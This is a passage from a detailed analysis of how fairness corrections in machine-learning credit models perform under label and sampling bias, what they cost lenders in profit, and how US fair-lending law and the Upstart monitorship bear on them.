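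Recovery was also poor when outcomes were noisier in one group than in the other. But this experiment enforced equalized odds, which already fails under label bias in Blum and Stangl's table, so the result isn't evidence against equal opportunity.

In the same tests, setting separate thresholds for each group worked about as well as imposing a constraint during training, as long as the theorem's assumptions held. The results diverged when those assumptions failed. With missing inputs, the constraint stayed closer to the best rule because it could give up a little fairness for accuracy. At least in this setting, whether the assumptions held mattered more than the choice between changing the algorithm and adjusting its outputs.

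### Scoring a model against the wrong answers

In most studies of fairness methods, the test data contain the same biased outcomes as the training data. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) point out in *Unlocking Fairness* that this makes fair models look worse than they are. If the records understate how often people in group B repay, a model that correctly approves more of the group's repayers will be scored as less accurate.

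Researchers built datasets with two outcomes for each person, one true and one biased, and made the true outcome independent of group membership. They trained every correction on the biased outcomes. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary model when scored against the biased outcomes, but they were more accurate when scored against the true ones, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more label bias.

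This result depends on the groups being equal at the start. Wick and colleagues also used the COMPAS records, in which the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, and treated those records as the truth. When the planted label bias was small, enforcing equal selection rates reduced accuracy even against the true outcomes. It helped only when the planted bias was large, possibly because the bias then exceeded the real difference between the groups.

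*ABCFair* (2024) reports similar results on real school performance data that include both biased and unbiased labels. It compares fairness methods trained, again, on the biased labels. Increasing fairness reduced accuracy against those labels but raised it against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a firm that picks a method by its score on ordinary test data may pick the wrong one.

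Testing on biased data can also make a correction look more effective than it is. In one of Akpinar and colleagues' tests, a correction seemed to improve the model's accuracy on the biased data as they planted more sampling bias, but its accuracy on the original data did not improve much.

### Overcorrecting when people are missing

Wick and colleagues next planted sampling bias by removing more and more of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes from the training set, while keeping label bias at 20%. The ordinary model became unfair to that group. Reweighting and a penalty on the gap in selection rates both overcorrected, and their models became unfair to the advantaged group.

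In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) gave a proof that explains why this can happen. Suppose that groups A and B have the same base rate in the real world, but good outcomes are missing from the records for B only. A model that gives everyone the correct probability will then show a gap between the groups on those records if the inputs help predict the outcome in B.

In the earlier example, two-thirds of B's repayers are missing from the records, so the people left are worse risks than B's real applicants. The correct model gives 300 of B's 600 applicants a two-thirds chance of repaying and the other 300 a one-third chance, for an average of 50%. In the damaged records, only 167 of the remaining 400 people come from the first group, so the model's average score is 47%. A penalty that raises this average to A's 50% makes the scores for B's real applicants too high.

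Label bias doesn't have this effect because it leaves everyone in the records. The correct model has the same gap on the damaged data as on the real population, so reducing the gap to zero is the right aim if the groups are truly equal.

Wick and colleagues found a way around the problem. They kept the penalty but measured the gap on a separate, larger set of people whose outcomes they did not know:

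(average score in B − average score in A)².

Because nobody was missing from this second set, selection rates stayed almost equal however much sampling bias they planted. A lender has similar data, since it knows the inputs of everyone who applied but the outcomes only of those who got loans. It could fit the model to its borrowers and measure the gap across all its applicants. This wouldn't help if people in B had stopped applying. The method also aims for equal average scores, which is wrong if the groups really repay at different rates.

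The evidence on reweighting is mixed. Favier and colleagues show that its formula exactly reverses one form of sampling bias, and Blum and Stangl's theorem also supports it. But reweighting overcorrected in Wick and colleagues' experiments and did worse than expected in those by Favier and colleagues, even against sampling bias. Favier's team couldn't explain their result from their theory, but they suspect that weights have little effect on random forests, the type of model they used. In the same experiments, training against an adversary worked best overall under label bias but did poorly under sampling bias.

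### Identical gaps with different causes

A gap in the records can be real or the result of bad measurement. Baumann and colleagues, several of them at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, built a generator that can produce both. In simplified form, it gives each person a score

S = a × resources − b × district − h × group + noise,

where group is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. People with above-average scores have the good outcome. A positive h means that past disadvantage has really made the good outcome less likely, which the researchers call historical bias. For measurement bias, they leave S alone but record S − m × group, plus some noise, so the group only appears to do worse. In their lending example, bank clerks are more lenient about men's repayment deadlines, so men seem more creditworthy than equally reliable women.

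They then tried several corrections on college admissions and lending. The table describes three of them.

| Planted bias | Remove group membership | Thresholds for equal approval rates | Thresholds for equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap in an input | No effect | Equalise approvals but reduce accuracy | Equalise true positive rates |
| Badly measured input | Creates a gap | Little to correct | Little to correct |
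| Real gap in the outcome | Equalises approvals | Equalise approvals but reduce accuracy | Equalise true positive rates |
| Badly measured outcome | Works | Work | Fail |

When an input is badly measured, the ordinary model can correct for the error by itself if its data includes group membership. Deleting group membership prevents this correction and makes the model unfair by every measure the researchers used. When the outcome is badly measured, deleting group membership helps, because the model can no longer learn the false difference between men and women.

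Blum and Stangl proved that requiring equal true positive rates can recover from label bias, but it fails in the last row, again because of where the errors fall. Lowering every woman's recorded score by the same amount changes the outcome only for women near the borderline. Suppose 100 of B's repayers are strong and 100 are borderline, and half of the borderline ones appear as defaulters. To approve 80% of the 150 recorded repayers, the lender accepts all the strong ones and 40% of the borderline ones. This approves only 140 of the 200 real repayers, or 70%.

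Equal approval rates worked so well partly because the planted error was simple. Baumann and colleagues note that group thresholds would be less effective if the errors also depended on other inputs.

The two rows for outcomes are the most troubling for a manager because their records can look nearly the same. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which adapts this generator to datasets of 10,000 people, notes that historical and measurement bias in the outcome are mathematically equivalent in its version. They have separate settings only to represent different causes. A firm can't tell from such data whether women repay less often or clerks record their payments more harshly, so it would have to check how the clerks work.

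It may be easier to tell label bias from sampling bias. Favier and colleagues show that each produces a distinctive pattern if people with the same inputs truly have the same chance of a good outcome in both groups. For example, three kinds of applicant in group A might have good recorded outcomes 0%, 75% and 100% of the time. If a third of group B's good outcomes are recorded as bad, B's rates will be 0%, 50% and 67%. If a third of B's good outcomes are missing from the data instead, the rates will be 0%, 67% and 100%.

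A lender could therefore check whether its safest applicants almost always repay in group A but often seem to default in group B. If so, label bias is a better explanation than missing records. However, the calculation needs accurate probabilities for each kind of applicant and assumes that the bias affects every kind equally. A real difference between the groups could also produce either pattern.

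### How standard methods hold up

A manager who doesn't know the source of bias might prefer a correction that works reasonably well whatever the source. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) tested nine widely used methods to look for such a correction. They used four real datasets, on income, bank marketing, credit and reoffending, and one synthetic dataset. From each, they made 100 training sets by removing different shares of the disadvantaged group's good and bad outcomes, and ten more by adding different amounts of label bias. They left the test data unchanged and ran each experiment five times.

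Many of the methods became much less fair and less accurate as the planted bias increased. Reweighting and an adaptive form of reweighting stayed stable. The version of the reductions method that picks at random among several models was among the most stable, but the version that keeps one model was very unstable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help.

Ordinary logistic regression, a simple scoring formula with no fairness correction, was also reasonably stable, and in many cases it was fairer than methods designed for fairness. Because a badly chosen correction can give worse results than no correction, a firm should include an uncorrected model in any comparison.

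The researchers also proved a limit on how much worse reweighting can do when people are missing from its training data, but the limit is too loose to be reassuring. It depends on α, the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. For a lender with 400 repayers in group A and 200 people in each other combination, α is 1/2. Even with unlimited data, the theorem then allows an expected loss up to 128 times the lowest possible (16/α³). The experiments are much better evidence that reweighting is stable.

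The study's most useful result for a manager is that a plain logistic regression trained on undamaged data was often both fairer and more accurate than most of the fairness methods trained on damaged data. This supports paying for better records where a firm can get them, but the study doesn't show how much better records would cost or whether the firm could recognise them.

### What planted biases leave out

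The real datasets in these tests already contained bias. The COMPAS data, for example, count arrests rather than crimes. When researchers treat such data as the truth and add more bias, they learn how a method handles the added bias, but the original bias remains in both the training and test data.

Invented data avoid this problem, but the results can depend on how researchers generate the data. In Favier and colleagues' experiments, a method that adjusts each input separately was less affected by growing bias than the others. They suspect this is because they generated the inputs independently of one another, which the method roughly assumes. Real incomes, debts and postcodes are related, so the method might do worse with a lender's records.

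Experiments that plant a known bias mostly compare ways of training a model or adjusting its outputs. They can't test whether a firm should predict something else, because the researcher has already decided what the true outcome is. They also leave out loan officers who override the model and applicants who give up after a refusal. They therefore provide good evidence about when algorithm modification and post-processing fail, but little about how often changing the problem formulation succeeds.

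Newer projects cover more kinds of bias. *FairSelect* (2026) generates artificial medical datasets, most with one type of bias each, plus a baseline in which no bias dominates. Its design also lets researchers test several corrections together. Inácio and colleagues simulated loan applicants with unequal wealth and added a way to trace how each correction changes the model's use of its inputs. This could show, for instance, whether a model became fairer by relying less on wealth or by using group membership to offset it.

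A lender can also plant bias in its own records. If it suspects that repayers in B are missing, it could delete another 10%, then 20%, and see which corrections still work. Akpinar and colleagues caution that this is informative only if the lender knows what bias its records already contain, and if the added bias has a similar effect to the existing bias. They recommend using their own tool only on synthetic data unless the user understands the real data thoroughly.

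## What each correction does to accuracy and profit

A correction that works in such tests may still cost the lender money. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that people who discuss fairness in business usually assume it will.

### Why fairness seems to cost money

Suppose the lender looks for the model f with the highest profit, U(f), in a set of possible models F. A fairness constraint limits it to the models in F that keep the gap between groups small enough. Call this smaller set C. Every model in C is also in F, so

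highest U(f) in C ≤ highest U(f) in F.

A fairness constraint lowers profit unless one of the most profitable models already meets it, in which case profit stays the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of airlines rescheduling flights in bad weather. The plan with the lowest total cost of delays costs some airlines more than others, and spreading the burden evenly raises the total.

But a lender has to estimate the profit U(f) from past records, and the inequality then applies only to the estimate. A constraint can therefore raise the profit the lender goes on to make, even though it can't raise the estimate calculated during training. For instance, a bank that underestimates how likely women are to repay loses the profit on every good loan it refuses them.

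### When the argument fails

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a trade-off is unavoidable only if there is a single best model, the data represent the people the firm serves, the training objective measures what the firm wants, and today's decisions don't affect future profits.

If several models are equally profitable, the firm can choose the fairest without losing profit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that predicted people's occupations from their online biographies. Removing explicit signs of gender from the text narrowed the gap between men and women without changing overall accuracy.

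When one of the other three conditions fails, a fairer model can be more profitable. Feedback is the hardest to measure. People who expect to be rejected have less reason to invest in their qualifications, and customers who think a firm is unfair may leave. An employer may also lose something by hiring less diverse teams. These losses don't appear in the records the model learns from.

The table applies the conditions to the six sources of bias. The rows on prejudiced assumptions and on staff extend De-Arteaga and colleagues' reasoning to cases they don't discuss in these terms.

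| Source of bias | Condition it breaks | Likely effect of a good correction on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Representative data | A gain, if the model had underestimated good customers |
| Biased recorded outcomes | Objective matches the goal | A gain, if the new outcome is closer to what the firm wants |
| Prejudiced assumptions in the task | Objective matches the goal | A saving, if the firm stops paying for useless predictions |
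| Uneven use by staff | Objective matches the goal, since estimated profit ignores overrides | A gain or a loss, depending on what staff know |
| Differential subgroup validity | None | A loss, unless the firm adds inputs or lets patterns differ between groups |
| Objectives that reward average performance | None, if the firm really wants the best average | A loss, unless a more flexible model can serve both groups |

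A broken condition makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even if the lender's records leave out many people in B who repay, a constraint that approves the wrong people in B will still lose money.

### Injustices that an accurate model passes on

Hellman's distinction between inaccurate predictions and accurate ones that reflect an injustice also helps to predict how much a correction will cost the firm. If a model underestimates patients' needs or borrowers' reliability, a better estimate benefits both the firm and the people misjudged. The correction may still be expensive if the firm keeps using the same flawed data, but the firm can often avoid this expense by collecting new data or choosing another outcome to predict.

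Now suppose racial discrimination has lowered some applicants' pay, and they default more often because they earn less. The lender's predictions can be right about all of them, so better data would still show the same gap in default rates. If the lender equalises approvals anyway, it gives up real profit. In the earlier example, equalising error rates cost the lender 60 of its 220 units of profit. If its records are correct, it would actually lose that amount, and it has to decide whether to accept the loss.

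Many gaps have both kinds of cause. Blattner and Nelson estimate that better information would close only about half the gap in American mortgage approvals.

### What corrections cost in credit scoring

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured the cost in profit instead of accuracy. They tested eight corrections on seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each, and treated applicants under 25 as the protected group. They assumed that a repaid loan earns 26.64% of the amount lent, and that the lender loses nothing in 55% of defaults, the whole loan in 10%, and part of it in the rest.

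The table shows the average change compared with an ordinary model.

| Correction | What it does | Profit | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Weights records by group and outcome | −23% | 61% smaller |
| Disparate impact remover | Alters inputs so that they reveal less about group | −11% | 5% smaller |
| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that depend on group | −4% | 9% smaller |
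| Adversarial training | Trains against a model that guesses group | −14% | 3% smaller |
| Meta fair algorithm | Trains under a limit on group differences | −7% | 21% larger |
| Reject-option classification | Reverses borderline decisions | −31% | 75% smaller |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Adjusts decisions to equalise error rates | −60% | 11% larger |
| Platt scaling by group | Makes a score mean the same risk in each group | −27% | 108% larger |

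Every correction reduced profit, and three also widened the gap. The wider gap is less surprising for Platt scaling, which is designed for a different kind of fairness, than for equalized odds post-processing, which is meant to reduce that gap.

Small samples may partly explain that failure. The researchers fitted each adjustment on a fifth of the training data. In the smallest dataset, that was 120 applicants, about 23 of them under 25. At the dataset's overall default rate of 30%, about seven of those 23 would have defaulted, far too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

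The best results cost much less profit than the average ones. Kozodoi and colleagues kept only the models that no other model beat on both profit and fairness. Among these, reducing the gap in error rates to below 20 percentage points cost about 5% of profit, while removing it completely cost more than 35%.

The 5% figure, often cited as reassurance that fairness costs little, may understate the loss for some lenders. A gap of 20 points is so large that the lender in the original example, whose gaps were ten points, would already pass. The researchers also picked the best models by their results on the test data, so a firm that has to choose in advance may do worse. Under their assumptions, an average default loses 27.5% of the loan, about as much as a good loan earns. A lender whose defaults lose four or six times what a good loan earns would probably lose more on each risky approval.

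### Programmes with a fixed number of places

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when an organisation has to choose a fixed number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could reach only some of those who needed them. They set a separate cut-off for each group so that each programme reached the same share of the people in need in every group. This reduced the disparities substantially and barely changed accuracy.

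Swapping people near a cut-off reduces accuracy only slightly because their scores are similar. Suppose a programme with 100 places replaces ten people who each have a 62% chance of needing help with ten others who each have a 60% chance. On average, it would reach only 0.2 fewer people in need. The loss would be larger if the programme had to go much further down the list for one group. A lender differs from these programmes because it can make as many loans as it likes, and it loses far more on each bad loan than a programme does on a wasted place.

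### Why the rankings keep changing

If one correction consistently reduced performance the least, a firm could adopt it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for one in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They tested 17 methods, counting variants, on eight tasks from five datasets, with seven types of model and 50 repetitions of each test.

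The methods made predictions significantly worse in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures of performance, and accuracy fell in 66%. They significantly reduced the gap between groups in only 46% of cases, averaged over four measures of fairness.

To judge whether each method's trade-off was worthwhile, the researchers compared it with a deliberately crude baseline that replaces a random share of the model's decisions with the most common outcome in the data. Replacing all the decisions treats everyone alike but makes the model useless, so a sensible correction should lose less accuracy than the baseline for the same improvement in fairness. Reweighting beat the baseline, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of runs, compared with 13% for the worst method.

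Across all methods, 25% of runs made both fairness and performance worse. Chance may explain part of this, because the study compared single runs with the ordinary model's average. If the two measures varied independently, a correction that did nothing would look worse on both in about a quarter of runs.

No method was best in every case. Fairway, which cleans the training data and then tunes the model for both fairness and performance, was best most often, in 30% of comparisons. Another method, which alters inputs and outcomes before training, was best in 77% of comparisons on the COMPAS data with sex as the protected attribute, but in none of those using the census income or German credit data.

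A correction's effect also depends on the type of model. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) applied reweighting to Taiwanese credit records. It raised the ratio of women's approval rate to men's from 0.57 to 0.78 with logistic regression, but lowered it slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67, with a random forest.

A method can also improve one measure of fairness while worsening another. Cavus and Yardimci used logistic regression on US income data and resampled the records closest to the decision boundary. The ratio of women's to men's favourable decision rates rose from 0.32 to 1.12, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the ratio of their true positive rates rose from 0.93 to 1.77, so high-earning men became much less likely than high-earning women to receive a correct prediction.

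Ranking the corrections by profit gives yet another order. Reweighting did best in the comparison by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which used accuracy and similar measures, but it reduced profit by 23% in the credit study. Measured bias also depends on the choice of test records. In *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the same model can look almost unbiased on closely matched people and biased on the rest.

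These measures leave out how much refused applicants would have to change, for example in their debts, to get a different decision. Cavus and Yardimci calculated this and found that methods that made decisions fairer didn't reliably make the effort more equal between groups. Reweighting tended to make it less equal. The evidence is limited for small groups, because the German data included only 14 refused applicants from the disadvantaged group.

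### Comparing methods on equal terms

A method can also score better on a benchmark because of advantages unrelated to fairness. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identified two such problems in earlier comparisons with post-processing.

Researchers usually made post-processing close the gap between groups completely, while methods applied during training left some of it open. A model with a five-point gap will often be more accurate than one with no gap, even if its method is no better. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of post-processing that finds the most accurate thresholds for each group, given any permitted gap.

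The other problem is that the methods start from different models. Suppose a constrained model is right 80% of the time with a four-point gap, and an ordinary model with adjusted thresholds is right 79% of the time with no gap. To compare them, Cruz and Hardt first undo the corrections by choosing the group thresholds that make each model most accurate. If the constrained model then reaches 82% and the ordinary one 83%, the ordinary model has the better scores. With its thresholds adjusted to leave a four-point gap, it should match or beat the constrained model's original 80%.

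They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census bureau's American Community Survey, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million records. They tried 20 combinations, including reductions, learned representations and ordinary models, with 50 settings each. On each dataset, they took the model that was most accurate after this undoing and adjusted its thresholds. The result matched or beat every other model at every size of gap.

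Post-processing was also quick. One of the reductions methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it started from.

This is the strongest evidence that a firm with good data can get the best trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates by building the most accurate model it can and then setting a threshold for each group. The 60% loss of profit in the credit study may not contradict this, because that study used an older version of the method that tries to close the gap in error rates fully, and some of its datasets were very small. Cruz and Hardt used large samples and measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally, rather than profit.

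Their result covers only tabular data and equal error rates, and they treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Hort and colleagues warn more generally that results on public datasets may not carry over to practice.

A newer benchmark supports the advice to start with a strong ordinary model. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found that most specialised methods did not significantly outperform an ordinary model with carefully tuned settings. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and its learning rate affected both fairness and accuracy. If a study tunes its new method but not the ordinary model, it may credit the method with an improvement that came from tuning.

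Tan and colleagues also checked whether a correction made predictions worse for any group. A model can close a gap by making more mistakes about everybody, and an average can hide this. Their tests used images, so the results don't show which method is best for loan records. A lender can still run the same check on A and B separately.

### Language models and conventional methods

Firms now use language models for many tasks that once needed a specially trained model. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on income, reoffending and credit data. The researchers turned each record into a sentence, showed the language model 16 examples with known outcomes and asked it to predict the outcome of a new case. The eight language-model methods differed mainly in how they chose the examples, for example by taking equal numbers from each group. The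 eight conventional corrections included adversarial training and equalized odds post-processing.

The conventional methods were about 11% more accurate than the language model on average, and their gaps in true positive rates were 60% smaller. Much of the difference in fairness came from race in the COMPAS data, where the average gap was 49 points for the language model and 9.5 points for conventional methods. Without that task, the conventional methods' gaps would be about 35% smaller than the language model's.

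In the test on sex in the Taiwanese credit data, the conventional methods were right 81% of the time and the language model 67%. About 23% of those customers defaulted, so a lender that approved everyone would have been right more often than the language model.

Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers tried four stronger models, including GPT-5, only on the income data. Conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer models might do better. A language model can also write the code for a conventional model, but the study did not test this.

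Earlier studies reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. When Li, Zhang and colleagues switched from such a set to a realistic one, the average gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions rose from 7 to 16 points. Some of that increase is automatic, because a balanced set removes the difference in base rates between men and women. The gap in true positive rates between men and women stayed at about 9 points, but the gap by race rose from 9 to 17.

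Training two small language models on all the records made them much more competitive. On the income data, GPT-4o-mini reached 87% accuracy, compared with 85% for uncorrected conventional models. But language models trained this way had no significant advantage in any of the 18 fairness comparisons. The study also left out gradient boosting, which builds many decision trees in sequence and produced the most accurate model in Cruz and Hardt's income test. For a firm that already has a table of past outcomes, a conventional model is still the natural starting point.

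### When the records misstate the cost

Nearly all these comparisons treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Wick and colleagues planted biases in data and showed that wrong records can make a correction look less accurate than it is. Wrong records can distort estimates of its cost in the same way.

Suppose 90 of 100 applicants in group B would repay, but the lender's records list 15 of those repayers as defaulters. Each repaid loan earns one unit and each default loses four, so the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. The records show only 75%, so the model rejects all 100. A constraint that made the lender approve them would appear to lose 25 units (75 − 25 × 4) but would actually earn 50 (90 − 10 × 4).

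If staff instead record B's late payments too leniently, approving more of B will cost more than the records suggest. Rechecking a sample of outcomes is worthwhile before a manager rejects a correction as too expensive.

The benchmarks also leave out new data and changes to the target, although a new target more than tripled revenue in the simulated tax audits.

### Whether fairness rules discourage better prediction

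So far the lender has already had a model to correct, but a fairness rule could also change how much a firm spends on prediction. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that rules requiring equal results, such as equal opportunity, can make accuracy less valuable to the firm. A profit-maximising firm may then invest less in prediction, which can leave both groups worse off.

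In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 in A and 60 in B would repay. A repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses five. Without a model, the lender would lose money by lending to everyone in either group, so it lends to nobody.

A model that costs 90 units can identify all of A's repayers but only 30 of B's. The other 30 look just like B's defaulters. With one threshold for everyone, the lender makes 110 good loans and earns 20 units after paying for the model.

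The lender can safely approve only half of B's repayers, so equal opportunity would limit it to half of A's as well. The resulting 70 good loans wouldn't cover the cost of the model, so the lender doesn't build it. The 80 people in A and 30 in B who would have borrowed without the constraint get no loans.

The main reply, from Hardt and colleagues, is that equal opportunity gives a lender a reason to improve its predictions for the group it assesses badly. Suppose the lender can buy data that identify B's other 30 repayers. The data are worth 30 units without the rule and 70 with it, because under the rule they also let the lender approve the rest of A's repayers.

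If the data cost 40 units, the lender won't buy them without the rule and will lend to 110 people. Under the rule, the lender can spend 130 units on the model and data and make 140 good loans, so everyone who would repay gets one. If the data cost 60 units, the rule again leads the lender to build nothing. The rule can encourage or discourage investment, depending on the cost of predicting better for B.

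If a model works better for one group, a rule that allows some gap between groups takes away less of the model's benefit than a rule that allows none. A lender that has already paid for its model can't recover the money by refusing to lend, so the rule is more likely to affect its next investment than its current one.

Fu and colleagues' argument is theoretical and is strongest where mistakes are expensive and a model barely pays for itself. If a moderate correction costs a lender about 5% of its profit, as in the best credit-scoring results, most established lenders would still have good reason to invest in prediction. A new lender trying to serve people with little credit history might not, because it has to pay for data before it earns anything from those borrowers.

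## What the law permits at each point

The equal opportunity rule in Fu and colleagues' argument is hypothetical, because US law does not require lenders to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every racial group. A lender that set a separate threshold for each race to equalize those shares could be breaking the law. Some of the corrections that perform best in tests are therefore the hardest for American lenders to use.

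### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all lending, and the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. Both prohibit disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whether or not the lender is prejudiced. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), a report by a civil rights law firm, explains that a policy that distinguishes by race is disparate treatment even if the lender meant well.

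A credit model that uses a protected attribute as an input breaks this rule, with few exceptions, such as age in some circumstances. A model that uses a close proxy also breaks it. Lawyers often take a close proxy to mean an input that predicts repayment solely or largely because of its link to a protected attribute. Relman Colfax's examples are an applicant's immediate neighbourhood and preferred language.

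Disparate impact is harm from a practice that applies the same rule to everyone. Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers it is now in dispute, but the traditional test has three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. Could the lender meet that need in another way that has a smaller effect on the group?

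The lender in the original example approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which would raise a concern at the first step. That step compares everyone in each group without adjusting for income or credit history, because adjusting would assume that the lender has to use those inputs. The lender would probably pass the second step by showing a business need for its model. But if another model predicted repayment equally well and raised the ratio of approval rates from 0.67 to 0.83, it would be a less discriminatory alternative, and keeping the old model would be unlawful. In court, the lender has to prove the business need, and the person suing has to show that the alternative exists.

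A model that predicts equally well for groups A and B can still fail the legal test if a less discriminatory model would serve the same purpose.

No court or agency has set a number for how well the alternative has to perform. Some courts have asked for an "equally effective" alternative, and others for one that serves the lender's needs. Some lenders set their own limit, such as a 5% drop in a standard measure of accuracy.

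### Where each correction uses group membership

A lender can use group membership to evaluate a model, to train it, or to decide about a person. The table gives a rough guide to the risk of a disparate treatment claim, although a court would look at the details.

| Control point | Correction | Use of group membership | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | Predict a different outcome | Evaluate | Usually low |
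| Data collection | Ask everyone with a thin credit file for rent records | Evaluate | Usually low |
| Data collection | Offer experimental loans only to group B | Decide | High |
| Algorithm modification | Drop inputs, or choose among finished models | Evaluate | Usually low |
| Algorithm modification | Reweight records, add a fairness constraint or train against an adversary | Train | Disputed |
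| Algorithm modification | Fit a separate model for each group | Decide | High |
| Post-processing | Move one threshold for everyone | Evaluate | Usually low |
| Post-processing | Set a threshold for each group | Decide | High |

Setting a different threshold for each group is legally risky because anyone can see the difference in treatment. If a lender's threshold is 620 for group A and 580 for group B, an applicant who scores 600 gets a loan only if they belong to B. Employment law is more explicit. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

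Separate models have the same problem, since two people with identical applications can get different scores. Relman Colfax says that using them is itself a legal risk.

This is awkward for lenders because separate thresholds for each group did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests, and letting patterns differ between groups is De-Arteaga and colleagues' main remedy for differential subgroup validity. Adding a new input can sometimes have the same effect. If moving house means different things in the two groups, as in the earlier example, the lender could ask all applicants why they moved and score the answers with one formula.

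Changing the target is safer for a similar reason. Suppose the lender predicts money lost instead of late payments. It may use group membership to discover that late payments were a misleading target, but the new model scores everyone the same way. The change also helps at the second step of the disparate impact test if the new target is closer to what the business needs.

Collecting data is usually legally safe as long as the lender doesn't choose people by race or sex. The lender could offer experimental loans to a random sample of all applicants with little credit history and still learn about many people in group B.

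### The case for group-aware training

Black and colleagues report that regulators have dismissed many standard fairness algorithms for using protected attributes to change how a model behaves. The researchers see a legal advantage in methods that use these attributes only to compare models.

But comparing trained models using group data differs little from using that data in training. A lender might train 1,000 models without group membership and keep the one with the smallest gap, or it might use a fairness constraint, which searches for such a model automatically. Either way, the lender deliberately uses group data to choose a formula that can leave out group membership and give identical applicants the same score. It is hard to see why only using the constraint should count as disparate treatment.

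Some lawyers accept at least part of this argument. Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that US law does not forbid every use of race within an algorithm. Relman Colfax warns about separate models for each group and the improper use of protected attributes as inputs, but it does not rule out group-aware training altogether. It cites adversarial training among the newer ways to find less discriminatory models.

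Relying on this view is still risky for a lender. The risk is lowest when the final model doesn't use group membership as an input, which rules out constrained and adversarial models that need it. The view was also easier to defend when lenders had a clear federal duty to look for less discriminatory models, because they could say they used group data to comply with the law.

### The Upstart monitorship

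The most detailed public account of a search for a less discriminatory model concerns Upstart, an American company whose software assesses and prices personal loans for banks. Its model uses applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this.

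In December 2020 Upstart, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) and the advocacy group appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, the monitor would test for disparities and look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain" the model's ability to predict (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020).

Upstart had already changed some inputs. It had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. This adjustment used the college's racial make-up, not the applicant's race. The monitor did not test whether the changes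 had reduced disparities.

**Finding the disparity.** Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know applicants' race. Relman Colfax's second report (2021) describes how the monitor estimated race from surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. These estimates were for testing only and never entered the lending model.

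The monitor looked for alternatives if a group's approval rate was less than 0.90 times that of the comparison group, a stricter test than the four-fifths rule. It argued that a stricter limit makes sense for an automated model because engineers can change the inputs and measure the effect. The ratio for Black applicants was below the limit. Women were also approved at a lower rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. The public reports don't give the exact ratios.

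To search for an alternative to Upstart's model, the monitor avoided most standard fairness algorithms and adapted a method that lenders had long used on simpler models. It tried many subsets of the model's existing inputs, retuning and retraining the model each time. An alternative had to avoid creating a new disparity of practical importance for another group, and it had to perform about as well as the existing model or better.

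To define "meaningfully worse", the monitor measured how much the existing model's results varied between samples of borrowers. Upstart used a confidential measure of error, and the standard error of its average was 10 points, so the monitor decided that a model within 10 points of the existing one would probably serve Upstart's needs as well. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) describes two candidate models.

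| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with every group's ratio at 0.90 or above |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 was the best model within the limit, and it predicted default about as well as the existing one. Its extra error apparently came from its predictions of early repayment, which also affects what a loan earns. Upstart would have gained from either model because it collects a fee on each loan, but its partners would have borne the losses.

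The profit figures probably make the alternatives look worse than they are. They were calculated as if the existing model's predictions were correct, although the monitor found that this model overestimated defaults. The calculation also could not include good borrowers whom the existing model had refused.

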